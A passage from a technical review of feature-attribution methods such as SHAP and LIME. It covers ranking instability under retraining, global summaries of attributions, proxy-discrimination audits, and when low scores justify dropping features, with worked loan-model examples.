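Banding rarely changed the top three features in either ranking, and the median overlap before and after was 100% in all six cases. Banding would therefore usually make no difference to someone who wanted only a shortlist, but it could change the conclusion drawn from comparing the size of age's contribution with that of occupation.

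LIME's local R-squared didn't reveal the change either. Its median was 0.545 with the original ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 for all six encodings, including the one that changed LIME's age score three times as much as a rerun did. Two different explanations can fit the altered copies equally well.

### Retraining the model

When a bank retrains its model on the same data with a new random seed, the new model may make similar predictions using different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), three independent researchers, argue in their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that this makes some rankings of features by their overall importance to a model inherently unstable. They usually measure a feature's importance by averaging the size of its SHAP values over many records, ignoring the sign.

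Their argument has four premises:

1. The ranking is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important to the model being explained.
2. The ranking is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
3. The ranking is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order and allows no ties.
4. For any two collinear features, the training procedure can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

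These premises can't all be true. Suppose salary and income tax are collinear. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say salary above tax. If the ranking is also stable, it puts salary first for every model. But by the fourth premise, some model relies more on tax, so a faithful ranking for that model would put tax first.

The proof is valid, so what matters is when the fourth premise holds. Caraker and colleagues derive it for interchangeable features, meaning that swapping their roles in a model leaves its accuracy unchanged. Correlation alone isn't enough. They trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset and compared the rankings of every pair of models. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, appeared in opposite orders in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%, because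 one feature was clearly more important.

It isn't clear how much the true effects of two correlated features must differ before the features stop swapping places. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, features whose true effects differed by 0.2 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In another simulation with the same correlation and difference, they never swapped.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show an error in SHAP. If one model uses salary and the next uses tax, their rankings should differ. A lender that wants to explain the model it uses doesn't need the second premise. The result matters more to someone who claims that salary is the main driver of credit risk, or that any model trained this way would rely on it.

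#### Which results need further assumptions

The core theorem needs only the four premises, but the more specific results rest on added axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it to split records. Others give formulas for the number of splits on each feature in gradient boosting. Together they imply that, for two features with correlation $\rho$, the favoured one is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3. In the paper's experiments, the favoured feature had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on tree depth.

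Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This shows that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real training. They also argue that ordinary training makes the fourth premise unavoidable, though they call one step of that argument informal.

#### How common the problem is

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They consider this a low estimate because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their 10% threshold. The 68% is a share of datasets, not of features or comparisons.

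The breast cancer results show how much such figures depend on how the test is set up. When each model had its own training and test records, 162 of 435 pairs of features swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons. The number fell to 102 when all the models shared the same records and only the seed changed.

For neural networks on the same dataset, 380 of the 435 pairs were unstable. To check whether KernelSHAP's sampling was responsible, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background records. Only 47 pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from retraining. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on their two smaller datasets, but rerunning SHAP had the greater effect on their two larger ones.

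#### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different seeds and averages their importance scores. Interchangeable features should then get nearly equal scores, and the analyst can report them as tied. This gives up completeness to gain stability. The proof that interchangeable features have equal expected scores also rests on the added axioms.

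The paper's summary recommends using at least 25 models and states that this reduces swaps to below 1%. That was true of the simulated data, but not of perimeter and area in the breast cancer data.

| Models averaged | Comparisons in which perimeter and area swapped places |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% |
| 25 | 29.8% |
| 50 | 0% |

The last figure is weak evidence that 50 models are enough, because Caraker and colleagues trained only 50, so there was only one possible average over 50 and nothing to compare it with. They give a formula for the number of models needed, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' importance and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies between models. As the gap approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so for nearly equal features the analyst has to report a tie.

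The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model in use. If a lender's current model uses salary and ignores tax, DASH may still give the two equal importance because half of the other models use tax. These scores would poorly explain why the current model refused someone.

#### Audits for proxy discrimination

Caraker and colleagues claim their theorem shows that SHAP is unreliable for detecting proxy discrimination, in which a model uses a permitted feature in place of a protected characteristic. For example, postcode may be a proxy for race and also correlate with income. If postcode and income are about equally useful to the model, retraining could change which one ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit of a single model is no more reliable than a coin toss, and that two audits would reach opposite conclusions half the time.

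This conclusion is too broad. The two auditors examine different models, trained with different seeds. If they examined the same model with the same exact method, they would get the same ranking, and they could both be right if the model relied on postcode. The theorem also concerns only which feature ranks higher, whereas a regulator might object to any substantial reliance on postcode, even if income ranked above it.

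The figure of one half also holds only if the two features are almost equally important on average. At any usual significance level, the theorem allows a gap in average importance larger than the standard deviation between models. But if the gap equals one standard deviation, then by the paper's formula the less important feature ranks first in only about 16% of models.

A narrower version of the claim is still useful to regulators. Lenders retrain their models, and an audit of last year's model may not apply to this year's, even if the data and the accuracy have barely changed. An auditor who wants to approve a training procedure has to examine several of the models it produces.

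### Switching method

The last comparison keeps the model and the applicant fixed and changes the explanation method. The standard reference is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. They measured agreement by checking, for example, whether two methods selected the same top features and whether they ranked them the same way. According to Patel's summary, methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and practitioners chose between them using improvised rules of thumb.

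More recent experiments by Yaacov and colleagues also suggest this, though that wasn't their main purpose. They added events from a sequence in each method's order of importance and recorded how much of the sequence was needed to determine the prediction. For a neural network on one hospital dataset, LIME's ranking required 83% of the sequence and SHAP's only 25%. The figures would have been equal if the two methods had ranked the events identically. On a dataset of traffic fines, both methods required 22%, although equal figures don't prove that the rankings matched.

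The methods would disagree even without any randomness. For Applicant A, exact SHAP ranks savings first, while LIME with a very narrow kernel ranks employment status first. VARSHAP, the variant that measures how much the output varies near the applicant, ranks income first. Each method correctly calculates a different quantity, so running them for longer would not make them agree.

Switching methods does not solve the problem of retraining either. Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts. On the breast cancer data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 97% were also unstable under permutation importance. The researchers attribute this overlap to collinearity, but a large overlap was likely anyway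 because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance.

Two methods that agree may both be wrong about what the model uses. For example, LIME with its default settings and exact SHAP both rank savings first for A.

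## What an average of attributions measures

Suppose a bank has a table of exact SHAP values for all its applicants, with one row per applicant and one column per input feature. To describe the model as a whole, an analyst summarizes each column with one number and ranks the features by it. The ranking can change completely depending on which summary the analyst uses.

### Ways to summarise a column of scores

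| Summary | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Signed mean | Average the scores, keeping their plus and minus signs |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Ignore the signs and average the sizes |
| Range | Subtract the lowest score from the highest |
| LIME's square-root sum | Ignore the signs, add up the sizes and take the square root |
| Average over occurrences | Ignore the signs and average over only the records where the feature has a nonzero score |

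*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP, which averages the squares of the values, as the two most common global summaries. Mean absolute SHAP is also the software's default. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* shows one dot for each record's score on each feature, and its documentation explains that sorting features by mean absolute SHAP emphasises broad average impact over rare but large effects. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find features that matter a great deal to a few people.

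Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the square-root sum to help LIME choose which explained predictions to show a user. Taking a square root or dividing by the number of records doesn't change the order of the features, so the square-root sum ranks them the same way as the mean absolute value of the same scores. The average over occurrences can give a very different order for text, where most words are missing from most documents.

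### The averages for a weighted sum

The meaning of these summaries is clearest when the model is a weighted sum, $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j$. The marginal SHAP value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j(x) = b_j\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)$$

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Positive and negative differences cancel out, so the signed mean over the background population is zero for every feature, however large its coefficient.

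The same is true of any model if the analyst explains the same records used as background data. Let $m(S)$ be the average of $v(S)$ over all the applicants, which is the average output for mixed records that take the features in $S$ from one applicant and the rest from another. Both applicants come from the same set of records, so swapping their roles doesn't change the average, and $m(S)$ equals $m(\bar S)$, where $\bar S$ contains all the features outside $S$. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes the average by $m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)$. Adding it to the features outside $S \cup \{i\}$ changes the average by the opposite amount. The Shapley formula gives these two changes the same weight, so they cancel.

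A nonzero signed mean therefore shows that the explained records differ from the background, or that the calculation is approximate. It doesn't show whether a feature usually raises or lowers the output.

Ignoring the signs prevents the cancellation. For a weighted sum, mean absolute SHAP is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_j(X)| = |b_j| \times \mathbb{E}\,\big|X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big|$$

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of its values from their mean. Changing the feature's units doesn't change the product. If a lender records savings in pence instead of pounds, the deviation becomes a hundred times larger and the coefficient a hundred times smaller.

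But the product depends on who applies. If the lender starts attracting applicants whose incomes vary half as much, the score for income halves, even though a given raise still changes the output by the same amount. A feature that is identical for everyone scores zero, whatever its coefficient.

### A rare feature with a large effect

Suppose a lender's weighted sum includes two yes/no features. A recent bankruptcy lowers the output by 10, and 1% of applicants have one. A phone contract raises the output by 0.5, and half of applicants have one.

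For a yes/no feature with effect $b$ that a share $p$ of applicants have, mean absolute SHAP is $2|b|p(1-p)$. This comes to 0.198 for bankruptcy and 0.25 for the phone contract, so the phone contract ranks higher. Bankruptcy has a SHAP value of −9.9 for the few applicants who have been bankrupt and 0.1 for everyone else. The phone contract always has a value of 0.25 or −0.25.

| Summary | Bankruptcy | Phone contract |
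|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 0.99 | 0.0625 |
| Range | 10 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP among applicants who have the feature | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Share of applicants for whom it has the larger SHAP value, ignoring sign | 1% | 99% |

The two most common summaries rank the two features in opposite orders. Mean squared SHAP puts bankruptcy far ahead because squaring gives much more weight to large values. Neither summary is wrong. For 99% of applicants, the phone contract explains more of the gap from the average output. But a chart that ranked bankruptcy below a phone contract would badly mislead someone who wants to know what could get an application rejected.

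### The loan model's global scores

The exact SHAP values for the loan model follow a simple pattern.

| Feature | SHAP value for a salaried applicant | SHAP value for a self-employed applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.75 × income | 0.25 × income |
| Savings | 0.25 × savings | 0.75 × savings |
| Employment status | 0.25 × (income − savings) | 0.25 × (savings − income) |

If the two scores are normally distributed, the average size of each is about 0.80. Half the applicants are in each group, so mean absolute SHAP for income is the average of 0.75 × 0.80 and 0.25 × 0.80, which is 0.40. The value for savings is also 0.40. The difference between the two scores has an average size of about 1.13, and mean absolute SHAP for employment status is a quarter of that, or 0.28.

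This ranking does not describe any individual applicant. The chart shows income and savings as equally important, but each applicant's output depends on only one of them. Employment status ranks last, although it determines which score counts for each applicant.

A very different model would produce the same chart:

$$f' = 0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.5 \times \text{savings} + 0.56 \times E$$

This model has no interaction and treats both groups alike, apart from a fixed bonus for being salaried. It would give Applicant A an output of 1.81 instead of 0.5. Changing the sign of any coefficient would also leave the chart unchanged, so a lender that penalised high incomes would get the same bars as one that rewarded them.

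Averaging loses some of the information in the individual SHAP values. For exactly three quarters of applicants, the largest SHAP value, ignoring sign, belongs to the score that the model uses for them. Applicant A is in the other quarter. The individual values are therefore a flawed but useful guide to which rule applies, while the two global scores of 0.40 do not show that there are two rules.

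The global scores also change with the mix of applicants. If nine in ten were salaried, they would be about 0.72 for income, 0.10 for employment status and 0.08 for savings. Savings would come last, although they would still determine every self-employed applicant's output. (Averaging within each employment group is a possible remedy, with problems of its own that the section on subgroup claims covers.)

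### Common words and influential words

Researchers noticed early on that the choice of average matters. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) sets out two assumptions behind LIME's square-root sum. The first is that a higher attribution means a larger effect on the model's predictions, and the second is that words that occur more often matter more. The first assumption is reasonable within one explanation but less so between documents, because the size of a word's score also depends on how many words the explanation contains and on the prediction the explanation has to match.

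Suppose LIME explains 1,000 reviews. "Refund" appears in 10 of them with a score of 0.5 each time, and "the" appears in 900 with a score of 0.01 each time. The square root of the summed scores is about 2.2 for "refund" and 3 for "the", so "the" ranks higher even though its effect in any one review is tiny.

Averaging over occurrences corrects this, giving "refund" 0.5 and "the" 0.01. But van der Linden and colleagues point out that averaging assumes a word has a similar effect wherever it appears. A word that strongly indicates one topic may also appear in documents about other topics, where it has little effect, and those appearances lower its average.

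They therefore proposed another score for models that sort documents into classes. It multiplies the square-root sum by a weight that is close to 1 if nearly all of a word's importance falls in one class and close to 0 if the word matters about equally in all of them.

They tested the three scores on two neural networks. One classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted posts from 20 newsgroups by topic, with about 75% accuracy. For each document, they deleted words in order of global importance and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. They compared these results with those from deleting words at random.

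Deleting words in the order given by LIME's square-root sum was only slightly more effective than deleting random words, and for the first few deletions it was no more effective. The two alternatives, averaging over occurrences and the class-weighted score, both did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead on the reviews, and the class-weighted score was ahead on the newsgroups. LIME's most important words for each newsgroup included common words and punctuation marks.

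The test measures a word's effect in a document that contains it, so it favours the average over occurrences and gives no credit for how common the word is. The square-root sum is closer to measuring a word's share of all the attributions in the collection. Still, a user who sees a word at the top of an importance chart would expect deleting it to matter, and deleting a word that LIME's score ranked at the top usually mattered no more than deleting a random one.

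### How developers use the ranking

For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers about how they used explanation tools. All ten said they used rankings of features by mean absolute score somewhere in their work, although the interviews weren't designed to be about global rankings. They used the rankings to check that a model had learned something sensible, decide which features to examine further and explain the model to colleagues.

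The developers knew the ranking had faults, and some complained that it overlooks features that are rare but have a large influence when present. They were experienced users, and some had written about the tools or contributed code to them, so their habits probably don't come from ignorance.

Okeson and colleagues compared the usual ranking with rankings by range (defined above), typical range, and frequency in the top three. The typical range is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's scores, which removes the influence of a few extreme records. The frequency in the top three is the share of records in which the feature has one of the three largest scores, ignoring sign.

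They applied all four to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week scored lower, at 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

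In the bankruptcy example, averaging ranked a rare, strong effect below a common, weak one. In the census model, by contrast, it ranked capital gain above hours worked, although capital gain was a leading feature for fewer people. The mean combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by either one alone.

The other summaries can also be misleading. In the bankruptcy example, the typical range for bankruptcy is zero, because 99% of applicants have the same SHAP value for it. When features are ranked by range, a single data-entry error can put one at the top.

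In a follow-up study, seven of the developers described a model after seeing the usual chart, then again after seeing all four rankings. The extra rankings made them less sure of what the model had learned. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they thought the single chart made developers overconfident. Five of the seven treated disagreements between the rankings as a reason to investigate. One looked into a feature that often appeared in the top three and found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is almost certainly an error or a missing value.

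Everyone saw the single chart first, so some of the added doubt may have come from looking at the model a second time. The developers also worried about the time needed to explore the other rankings, and one said this step would be easy to skip under the deadlines common in industry.

### Losing direction in a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares average SHAP scores with individual ones, using features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Xie and Al-Moubayed extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which are inactive for any given sentence. They then trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review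 was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers.

To measure each feature's actual effect, they switched the features off inside GPT-2 one at a time and recorded how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They did this for 100 sentences and compared the results with each sentence's SHAP values and with the average SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. The table shows the average rank correlation for features that were active in the sentence. A correlation of 1 means that the SHAP values put the features in the same order as the measured effects, and −1 means the reverse order.

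| Classifier | What was compared | Sentence's own SHAP values | Average SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction but may preserve information about which features consistently matter. (For the linear classifier, the difference in the size comparison could easily be due to chance.)

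The loss of direction was partly due to the test itself, which used the signed mean of the SHAP values. For the linear classifier, this mean equals a feature's weight multiplied by the gap between the feature's average in the 2,000 sentences and its average in the background, 100 other sentences from the same collection. The size and sign of that gap are mostly due to chance, so the sign of the mean doesn't reliably match the sign of the weight. In a related test that increased the features instead of switching them off, the direction of the effects had a correlation of 0.41 with the classifier's own weights and −0.05 with the average SHAP values.

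The size of the gap is less arbitrary than its sign because features that vary more tend to produce larger gaps, which may be why the averages still ranked features reasonably well by the size of their effects. The strongly negative correlations for direction are harder to explain. But Xie and Al-Moubayed compared one list of averages with all 100 sentences, so an accidental mismatch in that list could have recurred across many of them.

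All the correlations are modest, and the SHAP values were for the small classifiers, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the quality of SHAP, but it illustrates the problem with signed means. Mean absolute SHAP would have avoided the accidental signs because it reports no direction.

### Reporting more than a ranking

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, suggest keeping the usual ranking but reporting direction, uncertainty and stability beside it. Their method picks the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs. Each feature's coefficient, reported with a confidence interval, gives its overall direction. The method also refits the sum on random resamples of the records to measure how much the coefficients change, and reports an R-squared for the fit.

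They prove that a feature can be important without having an overall direction of effect. Suppose the output depends on the square of one feature plus a small multiple of another, and the first feature is negative as often as it is positive. The squared feature can have by far the higher mean absolute SHAP value, but its coefficient is zero because it raises the output equally at both ends of its range.

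Something similar happened with a random forest that Kim and colleagues trained to predict California house prices. The table shows three of the five features they reported.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Stability (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
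| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |

Average occupancy ranks second by SHAP, but the table shows no clear direction for its effect. Someone who saw only the SHAP chart might have assumed that crowded homes always lower the prediction.

For the loan model, the coefficients would be 0.5 for income, 0.5 for savings and 0 for employment status, with an R-squared of 0.5. The R-squared is a useful warning that the summary misses half of the variation in the outputs, but the figures don't show that the missing half comes from the model applying a different rule to each group. Kim and colleagues recommend adding interaction terms or making separate tables for subgroups when one table fits poorly.

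Another response is to keep several local explanations instead of averaging them. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) use an optimisation program to choose a limited number of simple models, each valid within a stated distance of one record. The program covers as many records as possible while keeping every simple model above a minimum accuracy. Two simple models would be enough for the loan model if their regions separated the employment groups. For a medical model with several possible outputs, the chosen set matched about 90% of the predictions it covered, but it covered only 40% to 50% of the records. Existing global methods covered every record and matched about 70% of the predictions.

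A confidence interval also needs a clear target. Kim and colleagues' intervals describe the fitted model and treat the choice of features as fixed. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses the Shapley values of many people to test whether a feature matters globally, but the test takes the trained model as given. It therefore leaves out the variation between retrained models, which the previous section showed can be large.

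Whitehouse and colleagues give confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP, treating both as properties of the people in the data rather than of a particular model. They found no earlier method for this. Averaging a fitted model's SHAP values doesn't work because the model's errors bias the result. Mean absolute SHAP is especially difficult to estimate because random errors no longer cancel once the signs are removed. For example, if a feature's true SHAP values were all zero but each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean absolute value would be about 0.08 however many records the analyst used. The intervals are valid only if mixing two people's records produces combinations that could really occur, which rules out data where one feature determines another.

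### Averages as a first look

One developer whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed called importance rankings "somewhat arbitrary", but still thought one could show whether a model relied on reasonable features. This is a good defence of rankings, because a model may have hundreds of features, too many to study a separate chart for each. A ranking takes seconds to read and gives the analyst somewhere to start.

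An average of attributions is also well suited to finding faults that affect many predictions. One example is the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", which was both common and influential. A high average would probably have exposed this fault even if the user hadn't looked at a message containing the word.

For a model close to a weighted sum, mean absolute SHAP measures how far each feature typically moves the output from its average. Even for the loan model, it correctly shows that each of the three features matters for at least one applicant. With exact marginal SHAP, any score above zero proves that the model's formula uses the feature, since an unused feature would get zero for every applicant. An auditor who finds even a short bar for a forbidden feature therefore has good reason to investigate.

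## What a global ranking does not license

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP is not enough to conclude that a feature near the bottom can be dropped, or that one near the top matters in the real world, though analysts often draw both conclusions.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, an analyst can drop a feature over a set of records if the model gives the same output for any two of those records that agree on all the other features. The other features are then enough to determine the model's output.

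A feature can have a mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero even when the model's output varies with that feature across the real data. In one counterexample, the data have two features, and every record lies on a ring when plotted. The model's output varies with both features around the ring, yet the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on it.

This is possible because SHAP combines one record's value for the first feature with another record's value for the second. Many of these combinations are off-distribution because they fall in the hole of the ring or outside it. The model's outputs for them affect the SHAP values but no real predictions.

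To build the example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the plane into a grid and used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to choose the model's output in each cell. They required the first feature's SHAP value to be zero in every cell on the ring and left the SHAP values in the other cells unconstrained. Among the models that met this condition, they looked for the one whose output differed most between two points with the same second feature. They also found counterexamples on much smaller grids, including a three-by-three grid with data in only four cells.

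The same thing can happen with job titles. Suppose a quarter of a lender's applicants are clerks, a quarter are managers and half are traders. Clerks and managers are always salaried, and traders are always self-employed. The model uses job and employment status as follows.

| Job | Output if salaried | Output if self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | −1 | 3 (never occurs) |
| Manager | 1 | −3 (never occurs) |
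| Trader | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

The average output is 0. If SHAP adds a clerk's job before employment status, the expected output rises to 1, because half of the background applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. If it adds the job after employment status, the expected output falls from 0 to −1. The two changes cancel, so the clerk's job gets a SHAP value of 0. For managers, the signs are reversed and the changes still cancel. For traders, the change is 0 in both orders.

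Job therefore has a global score of zero, and all the attribution goes to employment status, whose SHAP value is −1 for clerks and 1 for managers even though both groups are salaried. An analyst who dropped job from the model could not tell clerks from managers.

This failure requires both an interaction in the model and dependence between the features. If the features were independent, every combination of their values would be possible. If the model had no interactions, a feature's SHAP values would depend only on its own value, and they could all be zero only if the feature had no effect.

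An exact cancellation like this is unlikely to arise by accident. But ordinary training does little to ensure that a model's outputs are sensible for impossible applicants, and someone with a motive can choose those outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

### Shuffling the columns

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before running SHAP. Every column keeps the same values, but each row now combines values from different people. The analyst uses the shuffled table both as the background data and as the records to explain, then averages the sizes of the SHAP values as usual. The SHAP software needs no changes.

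In the example above, an eighth of the shuffled records are self-employed clerks, for whom job has a SHAP value of 2. Another eighth are self-employed managers, for whom it is −2. Job's global score rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as the score for employment status.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an analyst can discard a feature over all possible shuffled records if and only if its SHAP value is zero for every one of them. The real records are among these, so a feature that meets this condition is also safe to drop for real people.

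They also prove a version for scores that are merely small. Suppose a model has $M$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's score on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that ignores the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\big] < M^2\varepsilon$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled record. In other words, dropping the feature need not cause a large average squared error.

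#### Why it works

The general proof splits a SHAP value into two averages, one over the cases where the feature is known and one over the cases where it isn't. The second average can't depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is always zero, the two averages are equal, so the first can't depend on the feature either. The difficult step is to show that the model itself must then ignore the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this with Lie theory, a branch of algebra that deals with operations whose order matters.

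Shuffling makes the features independent, which allows a simpler argument. One can write any model as the sum of a constant, an effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair of features, and so on. In the loan model, income appears in two terms, 0.5 × income and (*E* − 0.5) × income, where *E* is 1 for salaried applicants and 0 for the self-employed. SHAP divides each term equally among the features in it. Income gets all of the first term and half of the second, or 0.75 × income for a salaried applicant, as in the earlier table.

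When the features are independent, the parts of a feature's SHAP value are uncorrelated. They can cancel for some records but not for all of them, so a feature whose SHAP value is always zero does not affect the model's output. In the job example, being a clerk has an effect of 1 by itself and an interaction of −2 with being salaried. For every real clerk, half of the −2 cancels the 1. For the self-employed clerks in the shuffled data, the interaction is 2, so half of it plus the 1 gives a SHAP value of 2.

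This also explains the factor of $M^2$. If a part involves all $M$ features, each feature gets only $1/M$ of it, so a small SHAP value can come from a part that is $M$ times as large. The formula squares the error, which turns the factor of $M$ into $M^2$.

#### What the guarantee costs

The bound is weak unless the score is tiny. A function that always returns 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, whatever the model. With ten features, the theorem improves on this only if the score is below 0.0025. With thirty, the score has to be below about 0.0003.

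A more basic problem is that the shuffled scores average over people who don't exist. If a model uses a feature only for such people, it will get a positive score even though dropping it would harm no real applicant. The scores are therefore suited to deciding which features to drop, but not to describing how the model treats its actual applicants.

The error bound is also an average over the shuffled records, so unless the score is exactly zero, the error could fall entirely on the combinations that occur in real life. If those make up only 1% of the shuffled records, an average squared error of 0.001 could mean an average squared error of 0.1 for them and zero for the rest.

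Shuffling does help when an analyst wants to drop several features together. Suppose a file lists salary twice, and the model averages the two columns. On the real data, the analyst could discard either column because the other contains the same number, but could not discard both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that on the shuffled data, an analyst who can discard each of several features separately can also discard them all together.

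They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, because better methods exist. They wanted to find out when a common practice is sound.

#### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's estimates have no known error bound, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a similar result for KernelSHAP itself. If a feature's average KernelSHAP score on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $M^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$.

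The extra term, $\eta$, measures how far the computed scores are from the values KernelSHAP would converge to with unlimited data. The proof requires only that those values be suitably weighted combinations of the same averages that SHAP uses, so they don't have to be the true SHAP values.

Earlier research found $\eta$ to be small, but the bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small compared with the thresholds above. For a model with ten features, an $\eta$ of 0.0025 would make the bound useless even if the feature's score were zero.

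### From the model to the world

Scientists seldom delete features because of a low SHAP score. In examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected from environmental, physical and medical science, researchers mostly used the scores to choose what to examine further. One study of wastewater treatment selected the top 4 of 32 features, and a study of physiological ageing selected the top 20 of 48. These researchers used the model only to learn about pollutants and ageing.

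Suppose blood pressure ranks first in a model that predicts a disease. To conclude that blood pressure matters for the disease, a researcher has to assume that:

- the model predicts the disease accurately
- other models that predict it equally well would also rank blood pressure highly
- the value function, which determines what SHAP does about unknown features, suits the researcher's question
- the link between blood pressure and the disease is causal, if "matters" means that changing one would change the other.

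#### Accuracy

SHAP will produce a full ranking of features for any model, even one that detects heart attacks no better than a coin toss. Such a ranking would describe the model correctly but contain almost no information about heart attacks.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy helps. They simulated 81 datasets so that they knew exactly how each outcome depended on the features. The datasets had 5,000 records each and differed in the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several types of model, chose the best and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

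They compared the explanations with the truth in two ways. Direction alignment is how often the explanation and the true outcome move the same way when one feature changes. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between two global rankings, one from explaining the trained model and one from explaining the true process with the same method.

Both measures were high on average, but each was much lower on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, which means the ranking was badly scrambled, and LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing. In a separate test with models of 70% to 90% accuracy, SHAP's direction alignment rose by about 0.10 with each additional five percentage points of accuracy.

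(Strength alignment is a generous test, because it uses SHAP's ranking of the true process as the right answer. If loan repayments followed the loan model's rule and a new model learned that rule perfectly, its strength alignment would be 1. The ranking would still put employment status last.)

#### Agreement between equally good models

Equally accurate models can rank features very differently, as the four heart-attack models trained on UK Biobank data did, so high accuracy isn't enough to justify trusting a global ranking. Wang and colleagues found the same problem across 81 datasets. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of twenty in one model and eleventh in another. On average, though, a feature's best and worst ranks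 differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of twenty.

This suggests that researchers can check a ranking without knowing the truth by training several equally good models and comparing their rankings. In the simulations, agreement between the SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with strength alignment, but only 0.33 with direction alignment. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no help in judging the rankings, with a correlation of 0.09.

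Averaging the explanations of the ten models made SHAP's directions somewhat more accurate, but results were still poor on some datasets. Comparing the models' rankings also can't reveal a fault that all the good models share, such as reliance on the same misleading feature.

#### A question that suits the value function

*Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* ranks predictors of calcium deposits in the coronary arteries. The top five were age, sex, high blood pressure, pulse and fatty liver disease. According to the paper, some predictors were correlated, so their SHAP values may reflect information they share. Conditional SHAP would be a better choice than marginal SHAP for finding everything associated with the deposits.

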